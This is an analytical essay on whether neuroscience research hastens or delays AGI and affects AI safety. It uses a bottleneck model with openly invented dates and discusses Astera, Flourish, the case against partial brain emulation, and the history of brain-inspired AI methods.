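# Does progress in neuroscience bring AGI closer or push it back?

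## What the question asks, and how bottlenecks decide the answer

People in AI safety and research policy disagree about whether progress in neuroscience brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including new science. The human brain is the only existing example of general intelligence, so engineers might find the algorithms for a machine that matches it by understanding it better. But that understanding might come too late to help, because AI developers now make much of their progress by training large neural networks on more data with more computing power, and they may reach AGI that way without learning anything more about brains.

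Another hope is that neuroscience will help make AI safe. Most people are born with drives that lead them to care about others, and a researcher who knew how those drives work might be able to build something similar into an AI. Some people also want to copy human brains into software, before or instead of building any other kind of AGI.

Which of these hopes or fears comes true depends on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a missing ingredient that a goal requires, and it binds when it is the last one missing. Different gaps in knowledge may be holding back AI capability and AI safety. If so, the same discovery about the brain could bring AGI sooner, give safety researchers a head start, or change nothing, depending on which other ingredients are already in place.

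### The main terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much capability they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it as human performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, require only most cognitive work, and take this to include most economically valuable remote work. A less demanding definition would be met sooner, leaving less time for neuroscience to affect progress toward AGI.

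*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that has at least the breadth of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least the same skill in each. It scores AI from 0% to 100% using the tests that psychologists give to people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such a score lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. It requires high competence in every essential ability.

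Whether a missing ability is a bottleneck depends on how AGI is graded. One such ability is continual learning, which is lasting learning from new experience while a system is in use, without a separate round of training. If AGI needs every faculty, a lack of continual learning could hold it back however good the rest became, but if strengths can compensate for gaps, developers might never need to close that one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead of comparing it with humans, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

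Capability is what an AI system can do, and safety is whether it reliably does what people would want. Alignment means making a system's goals and conduct match what its designers or humanity intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about which part of a system they are trying to align. In a minimal sense, an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Casper and colleagues also include goals and values, though they note that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Knowledge of human drives is most useful if alignment includes goals and values, since a drive is roughly a built-in source of goals.

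Brain-inspired AI is AI whose design takes an idea from neuroscience, however loosely, so the term covers every artificial neural network. Brain-like AGI is a much narrower term for AGI that runs learning algorithms similar to the human brain's without copying any person. Such a system would begin without a human's memories and would have to learn about the world for itself.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or brain region and the connections between them, and connectomics is the work of making one. Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image them under a microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have now finished several connectomes of the adult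 fruit fly, in addition to the much older one of the worm *C. elegans*. A connectome shows little about which chemicals pass between the cells or how strongly one cell affects the next.

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner would. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation can produce them by any means. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was not there.

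Partial brain emulation is software or knowledge that reproduces some useful workings of the brain but not a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* depends on the claim that anyone working toward a whole emulation must first gain this partial understanding, which AI developers can use straight away.

The cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), the striatum (a deep structure involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head) mainly learn. The hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, supply inborn drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and send the learning parts signals about what went well or badly. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls these two groups the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem, and in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* he puts more than 90% of the brain in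 the first. In AI, the reward function is a close counterpart to the inborn drives. It is the rule that scores what a learning system does and so determines what the system learns to pursue.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* states the principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

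The idea dates back to at least 2002. In an essay on existential risks that year, quoted in *Differential technological development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022), and renamed it in their journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

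A technology can reduce the risk from a dangerous one by modifying it, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons, by protecting people without changing it, or by replacing it, as solar power can replace coal. Sandberg thinks work on AI safety methods should clearly run ahead of work on capability, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method of making it safe.

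Sandbrink and colleagues write that this approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and somebody can change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg expects the approach to work best where a safety technology acts directly on the problem, and worse for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. Brain research looks more like a general-purpose technology, because a single finding about how neurons change with experience could serve medicine, AI capability and AI safety, and the people who made it might not know where it would be used first.

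### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about neuroscience and AI often treat three questions as one: whether neuroscience changes when AGI arrives, whether it changes how safe AGI is, and whether one extra project changes either.

Neuroscience can affect when AGI arrives without affecting what goals developers give it, and vice versa. If developers reached AGI with no help from brain research, neuroscience would have had no effect on the date, but a good account of how human drives produce compassion could still help them decide what their system should pursue. If AGI has to wait for a theory of the cortex, a breakthrough there would bring AGI forward without helping developers choose its goals.

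Timing matters for safety because precautions take time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic theory paper, notes that scaling a technology up slowly leaves time to build institutions or find technical fixes. It models this with a rate λ at which a technology turns from harmful to harmless. In the model, λ never rises, and may fall, as the technology spreads, because harms are harder to mitigate at large scale. If that holds for AI, a year of safety work before AGI is worth more than a year of it afterwards.

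Funders mostly have to judge the effect of one extra project, which is a much smaller question than the effect of neuroscience as a whole. But a single project may matter a lot. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so one person joining or leaving can shape the field. Sandberg adds that a helpful project needs only one willing backer, so it can go ahead even if every other funder misjudges it.

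But speeding up a field doesn't always bring AGI closer. A project that completes a brain map two years early has no effect on the date of AGI if the map wasn't holding AGI up. Even if it was, the project brings AGI forward by less than two years if another laboratory would have finished the same map six months later. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* very roughly estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would reduce risk by 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. At that rate, the $100 million would have about a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe.

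The kind of project matters as well as its size. In a reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes wrote that he would weakly guess an unspecified emulation project to be harmful, but would first want to ask follow-up questions. He also counted certain connectomics projects among the things he was most enthusiastic about.

### The last ingredient and the first route

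A simple model shows when a discovery matters. Call any complete way of building AGI a route, and call the things it needs its ingredients: an algorithm, enough computing power, suitable data. A route is ready when its last ingredient is ready. AGI arrives by whichever route is ready first. With dates written as years,

date of a route = max(dates of its ingredients)

date of AGI = min(dates of the routes)

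The maximum and the minimum both have counterparts in ordinary technology. Sandberg observes that some technologies depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass, and in these cases the maximum applies. Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight, and until such a motor existed, better wings could not get a powered aircraft off the ground. The minimum applies when technologies can replace each other. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer, so the first computer had to wait only for the earliest of them.

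Emulation is a route to AGI that depends on more than one advance. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the task into scanning, which means reading out how a particular brain is wired, and "functionalization", which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. Emulation needs both, so if scanning were ready in 2040 but the rules weren't known until 2055, speeding up scanning would not bring emulation forward.

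Making a discovery sooner changes the date of AGI only if it supplies the last missing ingredient of a route to AGI and that route is then completed before all the others. Even then, AGI may arrive sooner by less time than the discovery did, because the route may still have to wait for its next-slowest ingredient.

In this model, knowledge also cannot delay AGI, because getting an ingredient earlier either brings AGI closer or leaves its date unchanged. Anyone who thinks neuroscience could delay AGI therefore needs a further claim about people's decisions, for example that governments would hold back other kinds of AI once they could rely on emulated minds.

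### An example with invented dates

This example has two routes to AGI, and all its dates are invented. Current methods, meaning bigger and better-trained descendants of today's neural networks, either reach AGI in 2029 or stall for good. The brain-like route requires the learning algorithm of the cortex, which researchers work out in 2045. Everything else that route needs is ready by 2035. Safety depends on understanding the reward circuits behind human drives, which researchers achieve in 2040.

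A split into one branch that succeeds and one that stalls is crude but not far-fetched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both a plateau near current capability levels and a dramatic acceleration as plausible scenarios for 2030.

The cortex algorithm would come in 2035 and the reward circuits in 2030 if all of neuroscience arrived ten years sooner. If current methods succeed, AGI would still arrive in 2029, because the brain-like route would still be six years behind, down from 16. If current methods stall, AGI would depend on the cortex algorithm, so it would arrive in 2035 instead of 2045.

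For safety, the quantity to watch is the "safety lead", which is the date of AGI minus the date when researchers understand the reward circuits. The lead is positive if the understanding comes first, and it depends heavily on which part of neuroscience speeds up.

| What arrives ten years sooner | AGI if current methods stall | Reward circuits understood | Safety lead if they stall | Safety lead if they succeed in 2029 |
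|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2045 | 2040 | +5 years | −11 years |
| All neuroscience | 2035 | 2030 | +5 years | −1 year |
| Reward-circuit work only | 2045 | 2030 | +15 years | −1 year |
| Cortex work only | 2035 | 2040 | −5 years | −11 years |

In the stall case, speeding up everything leaves the lead at five years, but AGI also comes ten years sooner, which leaves ten years less for laws, institutions and every other kind of safety research to develop. Speeding up only the reward-circuit work triples the lead. Speeding up only the cortex work reverses the order, so people would have brain-like AGI for five years before they understood the drives they might want to give it.

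If current methods succeed, knowledge of the brain's reward circuits arrives eleven years after AGI. Work on the cortex does not change that lag, while work on reward circuits shortens it to one year, so the knowledge still arrives too late. The shorter lag also matters only if knowledge of human drives is useful for a machine that does not learn as a brain does, and the model simply assumes that it is.

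"Ten years sooner" also assumes that both neuroscience dates shift by the same amount. More funding or better instruments might instead make all the work go twice as fast. General progress of this kind can shorten a safety lead even when it favours neither side. Counting from the start of 2027, the 13 years to the reward circuits would shrink to six and a half, and the 18 years to the cortex algorithm to nine. The lead in the stall case would then fall from five years to two and a half.

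Suppose next that the chance of a stall is 20%. The expected change in the date of AGI from speeding up all neuroscience is

0.2 × 10 years + 0.8 × 0 years = 2 years

and the most likely change is zero. Nobody in the example ever sees AGI arrive two years sooner. It arrives ten years sooner or on the same date. A person who says that neuroscience hastens AGI by two years and a person who says that it almost certainly makes no difference could agree on every number above.

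Averages can mislead in the same way about safety. With these odds, the expected lead is −7.8 years if nothing changes and +2.2 years if reward-circuit work arrives ten years sooner. Even with that speedup, the knowledge still arrives a year after AGI in four cases out of five, and the average is positive because the fifth case has a lead of fifteen years. How reassuring the average is depends on whether a long lead in an unlikely case can make up for a short lag in the likely one, which it cannot if a lag of even a year could end in catastrophe.

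### Where the model goes wrong

In the model, each ingredient is either ready or missing, and has no substitute. In practice, engineers can sometimes work around a missing ingredient. A learning algorithm that needs a hundred times more examples than a child may still be good enough for a company that can collect them, and a system that cannot retain what it learns from experience can keep notes. Where such substitutes exist, a gap in knowledge makes AGI more expensive and perhaps delays it, but does not block it. Neuroscience would then save some money and time, less than the model predicts for a binding bottleneck but more than it predicts for a non-binding one.

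Current methods and brain-like AGI can also combine, although the example treats them as separate projects. Current methods might stall for lack of a single idea, such as how the brain stores new memories without overwriting old ones, and progress again once somebody supplies it. Suppose neuroscientists would find that idea in 2037, eight years before they understood the cortex as a whole. In the stall case, AGI would then arrive in 2037, and the reward circuits would be understood three years after AGI instead of five years before it. If all neuroscience went ten years faster, the idea would come in 2027, and AGI would follow in 2029, when current methods had everything else in place. These dates illustrate the worry about partial understanding. Understanding a small part of how the brain learns could affect the date of AGI as much as a complete theory would, and it would probably come sooner.

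The last difficulty is that the dates depend on one another, because AI speeds up neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They attribute the drop to faster microscopes and AI that traces the cells. Much work remains for AI to take over. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers needed more than three and a half hours per neuron to correct the software's errors. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that checking a whole human brain at that rate would take about 300 billion hours. The essay predicts that AGI will remove that bottleneck entirely.

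The 2040 date for the reward circuits therefore makes little sense if AGI arrives in 2029. People would presumably use AGI for neuroscience, which might shrink the lag from eleven years to one or two. The lag could not become a lead, because AGI would already exist. Some of the work would also stay slow. According to the same essay, neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and preparing a whole human brain for scanning takes several weeks no matter how many machines are available.

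## The view that brain research would bring AGI sooner

Some people want neuroscience to bring AGI closer, and others want certain kinds of brain research to stop before it does. They disagree about whether an early AGI would be good for humanity, but both groups believe that the brain runs algorithms AI developers don't have, that research can extract them, and that developers would quickly use them. In the terms of the model above, they think an idea from the brain is the last missing ingredient of some route to AGI, or would at least greatly reduce the resources a route requires.

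### Searching for a design that works

One argument for this view treats building AGI as a search. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argues that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine are likely to work, and that engineers should study the brain closely because it is the one design known to work. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis still leads.

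A hint from neuroscience could shorten the search for AGI even if it ruled out most of the designs that would work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of a million candidate designs work and engineers test them in random order. They would need about 91,000 tests on average to find one that works. Now suppose a discovery about the brain leads them to test only the 10,000 candidates that share some feature with it, and that only one of the ten working designs is in that group. They would need about 5,000 tests on average, roughly one-eighteenth as many.

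But if 100,000 of the million designs worked, the engineers would find one after about ten tests, and a hint from neuroscience would save them almost no work. So the argument depends on how rare working designs are, and Hassabis and colleagues assumed they are rare without trying to measure how rare. Engineers also usually start from the best design so far and change something, rather than searching at random. This can lead them to a rare design without any hint, as long as each change is an improvement.

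Hassabis and colleagues expected neuroscience to help AI in two ways, and they supported this with a history of ideas that AI had already taken from the brain. The first way is inspiration, in which neuroscientists discover a new kind of computation behind some mental ability and engineers try to build it. The second is validation. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, that is a reason to put more work into the algorithm even if it has performed disappointingly.

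Validation may be the quicker way for neuroscience to affect the date of AGI, because it applies to methods that already exist. A company with twenty half-promising methods would learn which one deserved its best people, and it wouldn't need a brain map or a working model of a neuron to use that knowledge.

The paper focused on which problems the brain solves and which algorithms it uses, more than on how cells carry out those algorithms. It contrasted this approach with the Blue Brain Project, which tried to mimic neural circuits in detail. AI developers can therefore use brain research long before it is good enough to emulate a person.

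### Two large bets

The Astera Institute, a nonprofit funded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has made the larger of two recent bets on this premise. In December 2025 it committed at least $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain represents faces (Astera, 2025). Two months later McCaleb announced more than $1 billion over the coming decade for brain-inspired AGI research (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*).

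McCaleb wants the two programmes to inform each other, with discoveries about the brain suggesting designs and engineering problems suggesting experiments. Astera's *Neuro-AI* calls the brain "living proof" that a more efficient path to intelligence exists, an argument similar to one Hassabis and colleagues made in 2017. Its research questions include how an agent identifies which of its actions led to a rare reward, and how the structure of the neocortex (the main part of the cortex) could help engineers design systems that learn from little data.

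McCaleb also hopes that biological principles will make AI safer. He writes that they could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but his announcement offers no evidence for this. He also commits Astera to open science, so if its researchers did find better learning algorithms, every AI company could read about them, including those that ignored whatever Astera had learned about safety.

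Flourish, a New York company, has raised less but describes its goal more boldly. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) put its funding at $500 million in early June, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money from Bezos. Its founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive.

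In *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* (2026), Reardon told *Wired* that he wants to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less and keeps learning as it works. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a single chip in an AI training cluster uses more than 30 times as much, so Reardon's whole machine would use less than a tenth of the power of one such chip.

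Flourish plans to look for the brain's "core algorithm" in its own laboratory. Its researchers are focusing on cortical columns, small groups of neurons that run through the thickness of the cortex, and one of them calls the column the brain's "canonical computational unit". If the cortex repeats one basic circuit, understanding a single column might explain much of how the whole cortex learns, but the team would have to study each area separately if columns work differently from one area to another.

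Most of this has not happened yet. By the end of March 2026 Flourish had hired about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers, but its electron microscopes had not arrived, and according to *Wired* the founders had not yet worked out how to build the system they described. Greg Wayne, a Google DeepMind researcher who spends a fifth of his time at Flourish, said of joining, "I didn't know if they could achieve their goal". SiliconANGLE reported that the company expects a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a continually learning model on consumer devices before then.

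i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI*, a secondhand account, credits the company with a prototype that learns continually but with no product and no benchmark result. Without a benchmark, outsiders can't tell how much the prototype learns or how much it forgets in the process. In October, when Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, listed Flourish among the startups trying to make AI more efficient, the article mentioned its fundraising but no results.

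The published evidence that brain wiring is good for computing comes mostly from flies. According to i-SCOOP, Joshua Vogelstein of Flourish recently co-wrote a paper that found a fruit fly's neural network to be about ten times as efficient as a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Such a ratio depends heavily on the task and on how efficiency is defined. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that a network built on the wiring of the whole fly brain can learn tasks designed by people.

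*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) tried to isolate what the wiring contributes. The researchers built a network in which signals could travel only along the connections measured in a real fly, attached it to a model of the fly's eye, and trained it to recognise colours and shapes and to tell quantities apart. They then trained randomised networks with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. The fly's wiring did best among networks that were similarly economical with their wiring.

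That result supports the idea that evolution finds good designs, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers would want this one, because a fly's wiring has to fit into a tiny head, a constraint that data centres don't have. To bring AGI closer, a design from biology has to beat the best networks that engineers can build, which is much harder than beating randomised versions of itself. None of these experiments addresses the rule by which a cortex learns, which is what Flourish is mainly looking for.

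### Cheaper AI and more people building it

Even if developers could reach AGI without studying the brain, a more efficient method learned from it might bring AGI sooner by letting more people try. A brain that runs at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household might use in a year. If a computer running similar algorithms used a thousand times as much energy, its training would still take only 3.5 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt data centre uses in three and a half hours.

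If brain research made training cheap enough, universities, small companies and criminals could train systems that only a few very rich companies can afford today. Needing less data would also help newcomers, who can't easily match the leading companies' huge collections of text. Governments would find such projects harder to control, because they can keep track of a few enormous data centres but would have trouble finding a dangerous system trained in an ordinary office.

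The leading companies would benefit as well, and they might use the savings to build something bigger. Flapping Airplanes, an AI laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October to find ways of training AI with less data and computing power. Stanciuc reports that its co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, and that he said getting even 10% more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". The company isn't described as doing brain research, but its funding shows how eager investors would be for an efficient algorithm from any source.

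All this assumes that the brain's efficiency comes from its algorithms. Some of it may come from the cells themselves, and software can't reproduce that on an ordinary chip. Flourish is betting on algorithms. According to i-SCOOP, the company designs no chips and considers software the bottleneck. Flourish could be wrong about energy and still be right about data, because the number of examples a learner needs depends much less on what it is made of.

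### Why half an emulation might be worse than none

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the discoveries needed to emulate a brain could bring AGI sooner. The essay says a finished emulation would be good, because a person running as software would start out with human values, could make themselves more intelligent, and might then be able to stop other AI from wiping out humanity.

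The argument starts from the fact that some brain regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. Researchers will therefore learn to emulate the easy parts first and may spend many years with some parts working and others missing. The author thinks it conceivable but very unlikely that a project would spend 95% of its effort building a scanner, learn nothing about the brain in that time, and then get all the data at once.

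The essay counts even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, and the methods for making it, as partial emulation. Suppose an emulation project has emulated a mouse brain and is moving on to larger brains. An AI company could take the emulated cortex, make it many times bigger and train it with ordinary machine learning. The result would no longer be an emulation of a mouse, and nobody would have given it human values.

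The author expects AI companies to do this well because finding uses for such ideas is their job, and names Flourish and Astera as groups that would welcome better access to the brain. The author also thinks something similar happened when AI safety researchers published ideas about how intelligence works. According to the essay, this work sped up AI capabilities but did not solve alignment.

The benefits, however, come only at the end. A person's decency probably depends on many parts of the brain, and an emulation that lacked one of them might not be safe to run. The essay therefore claims that solving almost all of the problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. It also claims that a project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range.

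A little algebra shows what this claim depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a project produces something AI companies can use, and *p* the chance that it goes on to finish a human emulation in time to help. Let *H* be the harm from the partial results and *B* the benefit of the finished emulation. If no project can finish without producing the partial results first, it does more good than harm when

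*pB* > *qH*, or equivalently *p*/*q* > *H*/*B*

Here *p*/*q* is the chance that a project which has produced dangerous partial results also reaches the end. If a finished emulation were worth four times the harm done on the way, that chance would have to be better than one in four. The essay gives no such numbers, but its author evidently believes the chance is too low.

The author is worried about projects that set out to emulate a whole brain, because these have to find whatever makes it intelligent. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. The author also makes no strong claim that AI has borrowed much from neuroscience so far, and attributes the limited borrowing to neuroscience not having advanced far enough to offer much.

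Some readers replied that AI companies are already making rapid progress and that mouse brain research would help them little. The author answered that a plan to rescue humanity with emulations assumes that emulations can do something important that the companies' AI can't. Building one would then put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it. This is a strong reply to people who want emulations in order to rescue humanity, but a weaker one to people who want them for medicine or to preserve the dead, since those uses don't require an emulation to outthink an AI.

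### Ways around the problem

The essay considers several plans for getting the emulation without the danger. One is to measure as much of the brain as possible and fill the gaps with machine learning. Zanichelli and colleagues see some promise in this for small animals that researchers can record in great detail, and the fly-vision experiment above similarly combined measured wiring with trained behaviour. But training finds any algorithm that works, and most of these will not be the ones humans use. The author imagines an emulation that matches a person for thirty seconds and then drifts away because it doesn't learn the way a human does. Such a project would also have shown AI companies how to turn brain data into a capable machine.

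Another plan is to understand one small part of the brain well and copy it across the rest. A good model of a cortical column, for example, would save an enormous amount of work if it worked everywhere. The author objects that a part this reusable would be among the most dangerous partial emulations, since an AI company could copy it just as easily. Flourish hopes to find almost exactly this kind of reusable part.

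A single well-funded project could try to keep everything secret until it had finished. The author considers this implausible for work that would take many years and probably produce the most complex thing people have ever made. Staff who leave can take secrets with them. Outsiders might also learn that a method works, and even without the details they would know it was worth looking for. A government might keep secrets better than the author expects, but it would have to do so for the whole project, and one leak near the end could reveal most of what it had learned.

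Researchers could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, by scanning every atom and running the resulting copy. The author accepts that this could work in principle but expects any real project to need shortcuts, such as testing small pieces and building partial models of neurons. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of its cortex, so its tools would be dangerous even if its members had learned no theory.

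The last of these plans is to emulate only the fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes in cells and connections. That might keep AI companies from learning how the brain learns. But the author thinks such an emulation would be accurate for perhaps half a minute and could not form new concepts or lasting memories, making it about as useful as a present-day language model.

If this reply is right that an emulation without the slow changes adds little to what AI companies already have, a project could get a long way before it produced anything worth taking. Fast signals may well be among the easier things to emulate, so much of the early work could be fairly harmless. The dangerous stretch would begin when researchers understood how neurons change as they learn, and last until the emulation was faithful enough to trust. That stretch could still be long, but the essay's "anywhere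 between 5% and 95%" probably overstates its length.

### When the conclusion would fail

The author, who is not a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as recent, lists several ways the essay could be wrong. Most of them would change a quantity in the inequality above. If emulation were fairly easy, or came in one jump with no useful partial results, *p*/*q* would be close to one and the research could be worthwhile. If partial emulations were much harder to exploit than the essay assumes, *H* would be small. Emulating electrical activity alone might also be both easy and useful, and some kinds of brain mapping might help more than they harm.

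Another exception would arise if Flourish, Astera or another group the author fears had already found the brain's important algorithms but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project might then reveal little that was new, so *H* would be small, and it might make sense to race to finish a human emulation first. The author opposes this research today, but it could become a reasonable emergency plan within a few years.

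*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work, even after engineers distill them into something more efficient. If the same is true of an emulation's parts, AI companies would have little reason to use them, and *H* could be small. But *B* would then be smaller too, because an emulated person who couldn't keep up with AI would have trouble protecting anyone from it.

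## The view that brain research hardly changes the date of AGI

Discoveries about the brain can bring AGI forward only if AI developers use them. Some people think that developers have rarely done so, that most recent progress in AI came from elsewhere, and that one more brain project is tiny compared with the effort already going into AI. Two papers give different accounts of the history behind the first claim.

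Hassabis and colleagues trace both deep learning and reinforcement learning, two main branches of modern AI, to ideas from neuroscience. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, re-examines several of the same examples in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas mostly moved from AI to neuroscience.

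Part of this disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in its widest sense, which includes psychology and the study of behaviour, so an experiment on how a dog learns to expect food qualifies. But the success of such an experiment is little evidence of whether a brain map or a recording of neurons would speed up AI.

### Neurons and vision

The artificial neuron came from biology. By the 1940s physiologists knew that a neuron either fires or does not, and that it fires when the signals reaching it are strong enough. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts turned this into a mathematical model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Networks of these units can compute logical functions. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 how connections might change with experience, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described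 a network that learned from being corrected. But the biology behind these ideas was simple and is now about eighty years old.

Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images, also grew out of brain research. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many individual cells in the visual cortex of cats responded to light at one particular place on the retina, and that light just beside that place often suppressed them. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on these findings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a practical version to read handwritten digits.

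Gershman compared these networks with what Hubel and Wiesel had found. In a convolutional network, all the detectors of one kind in a layer are identical copies, each applied to a different part of the image. The cells in cats varied widely. The patches they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, and some were lopsided. Thirty-six of the cells responded to only one eye, while nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also found that in monkeys the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

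The assumption that every position in an image uses an identical copy of the same detector is biologically false, but it was very useful. Suppose a network looks for a pattern in a 5-by-5-pixel square at 10,000 positions in an image. If each position had its own detector, the network would have to learn 250,000 numbers. With identical copies, it has to learn only 25. So engineers took the general layout from neuroscience but got much of the benefit by departing from the biological data.

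Hassabis and colleagues can still fairly say that other features of these networks, such as pooling the signals of neighbouring detectors, came directly from recordings of cells. The influence later went the other way, when neuroscientists began using trained convolutional networks as models of the visual cortex.

### Learning from reward

Temporal-difference learning is a method for learning to predict reward. Hassabis and colleagues describe its development as "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning, the process by which an animal comes to expect food after hearing a bell. They stress second-order conditioning. If a light regularly comes before the bell, the animal starts to respond to the light too, even if food has never directly followed the light.

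The method explains this by learning from changes in its own predictions. Write *V*(*s*) for the future reward the system predicts in situation *s*, *r* for the reward it has just received, and *γ* for a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. When the system moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, its prediction error is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

and it adjusts *V*(*s*) in proportion to *δ*. Once the bell predicts food, *V*(bell) is high. Moving from the light to the bell then produces a positive error although no food has arrived yet, so *V*(light) rises.

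Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed this approach, published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on it in 1990. Gershman notes that the paper and the chapter drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning. He argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto might have found the algorithm in 1981. In the years between, they slowly worked out the mathematical structure of the problem.

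The data were therefore not enough, but Sutton and Barto may still have needed them. They wanted to explain how animals learn as well as to build machines that learn, and a pure engineer might have asked a different question. Still, the data came from watching animals behave, and knowledge of neurons played very little part.

Sutton published the algorithm in 1988, and by 1995 a program using it played backgammon at an expert level. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that cells releasing the chemical dopamine signal something very like *δ*. The cells fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward, and after training they fire at the cue that predicts it. If the reward then fails to come, their firing drops. Hassabis and colleagues later called the dopamine finding a validation of the method, but engineers already had good reason to trust it before 1997.

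Experience replay is a harder case for this view. A system that uses it stores some of its experiences and later trains on them in mixed order. DeepMind used this in the program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Without replay, the program would have learned from long runs of nearly identical moments, which makes training unstable. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory directly inspired the technique. In those theories, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records events quickly, and the cortex learns from them slowly.

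A well-known version of that theory, which they cite, dates from 1995. But the appendix of the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* dates experience replay to 1992. The 1995 version may well have encouraged DeepMind to revive replay twenty years later, but it can't have inspired the invention.

### Attention, backpropagation and transformers

Primates' visual attention moves around a scene, giving each place extra processing in turn. In 2014 DeepMind researchers built a network that took similar "glimpses" of an image, which helped it ignore clutter. The same year, another group built a translation program that chose which parts of a sentence to use as it produced each new word. Hassabis and colleagues see this as attention directed at the contents of memory.

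The kind of attention in today's language models is further from the brain's. It compares each piece of text with the others and mixes in information from them, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. Attention in primates saves effort by ignoring most of a scene, whereas a standard language model makes every comparison, so the computation required grows steeply as the text gets longer. Both select what matters, but it is hard to know how much the engineers needed brain research to come up with that idea. The 2026 essay rates the connection as weak.

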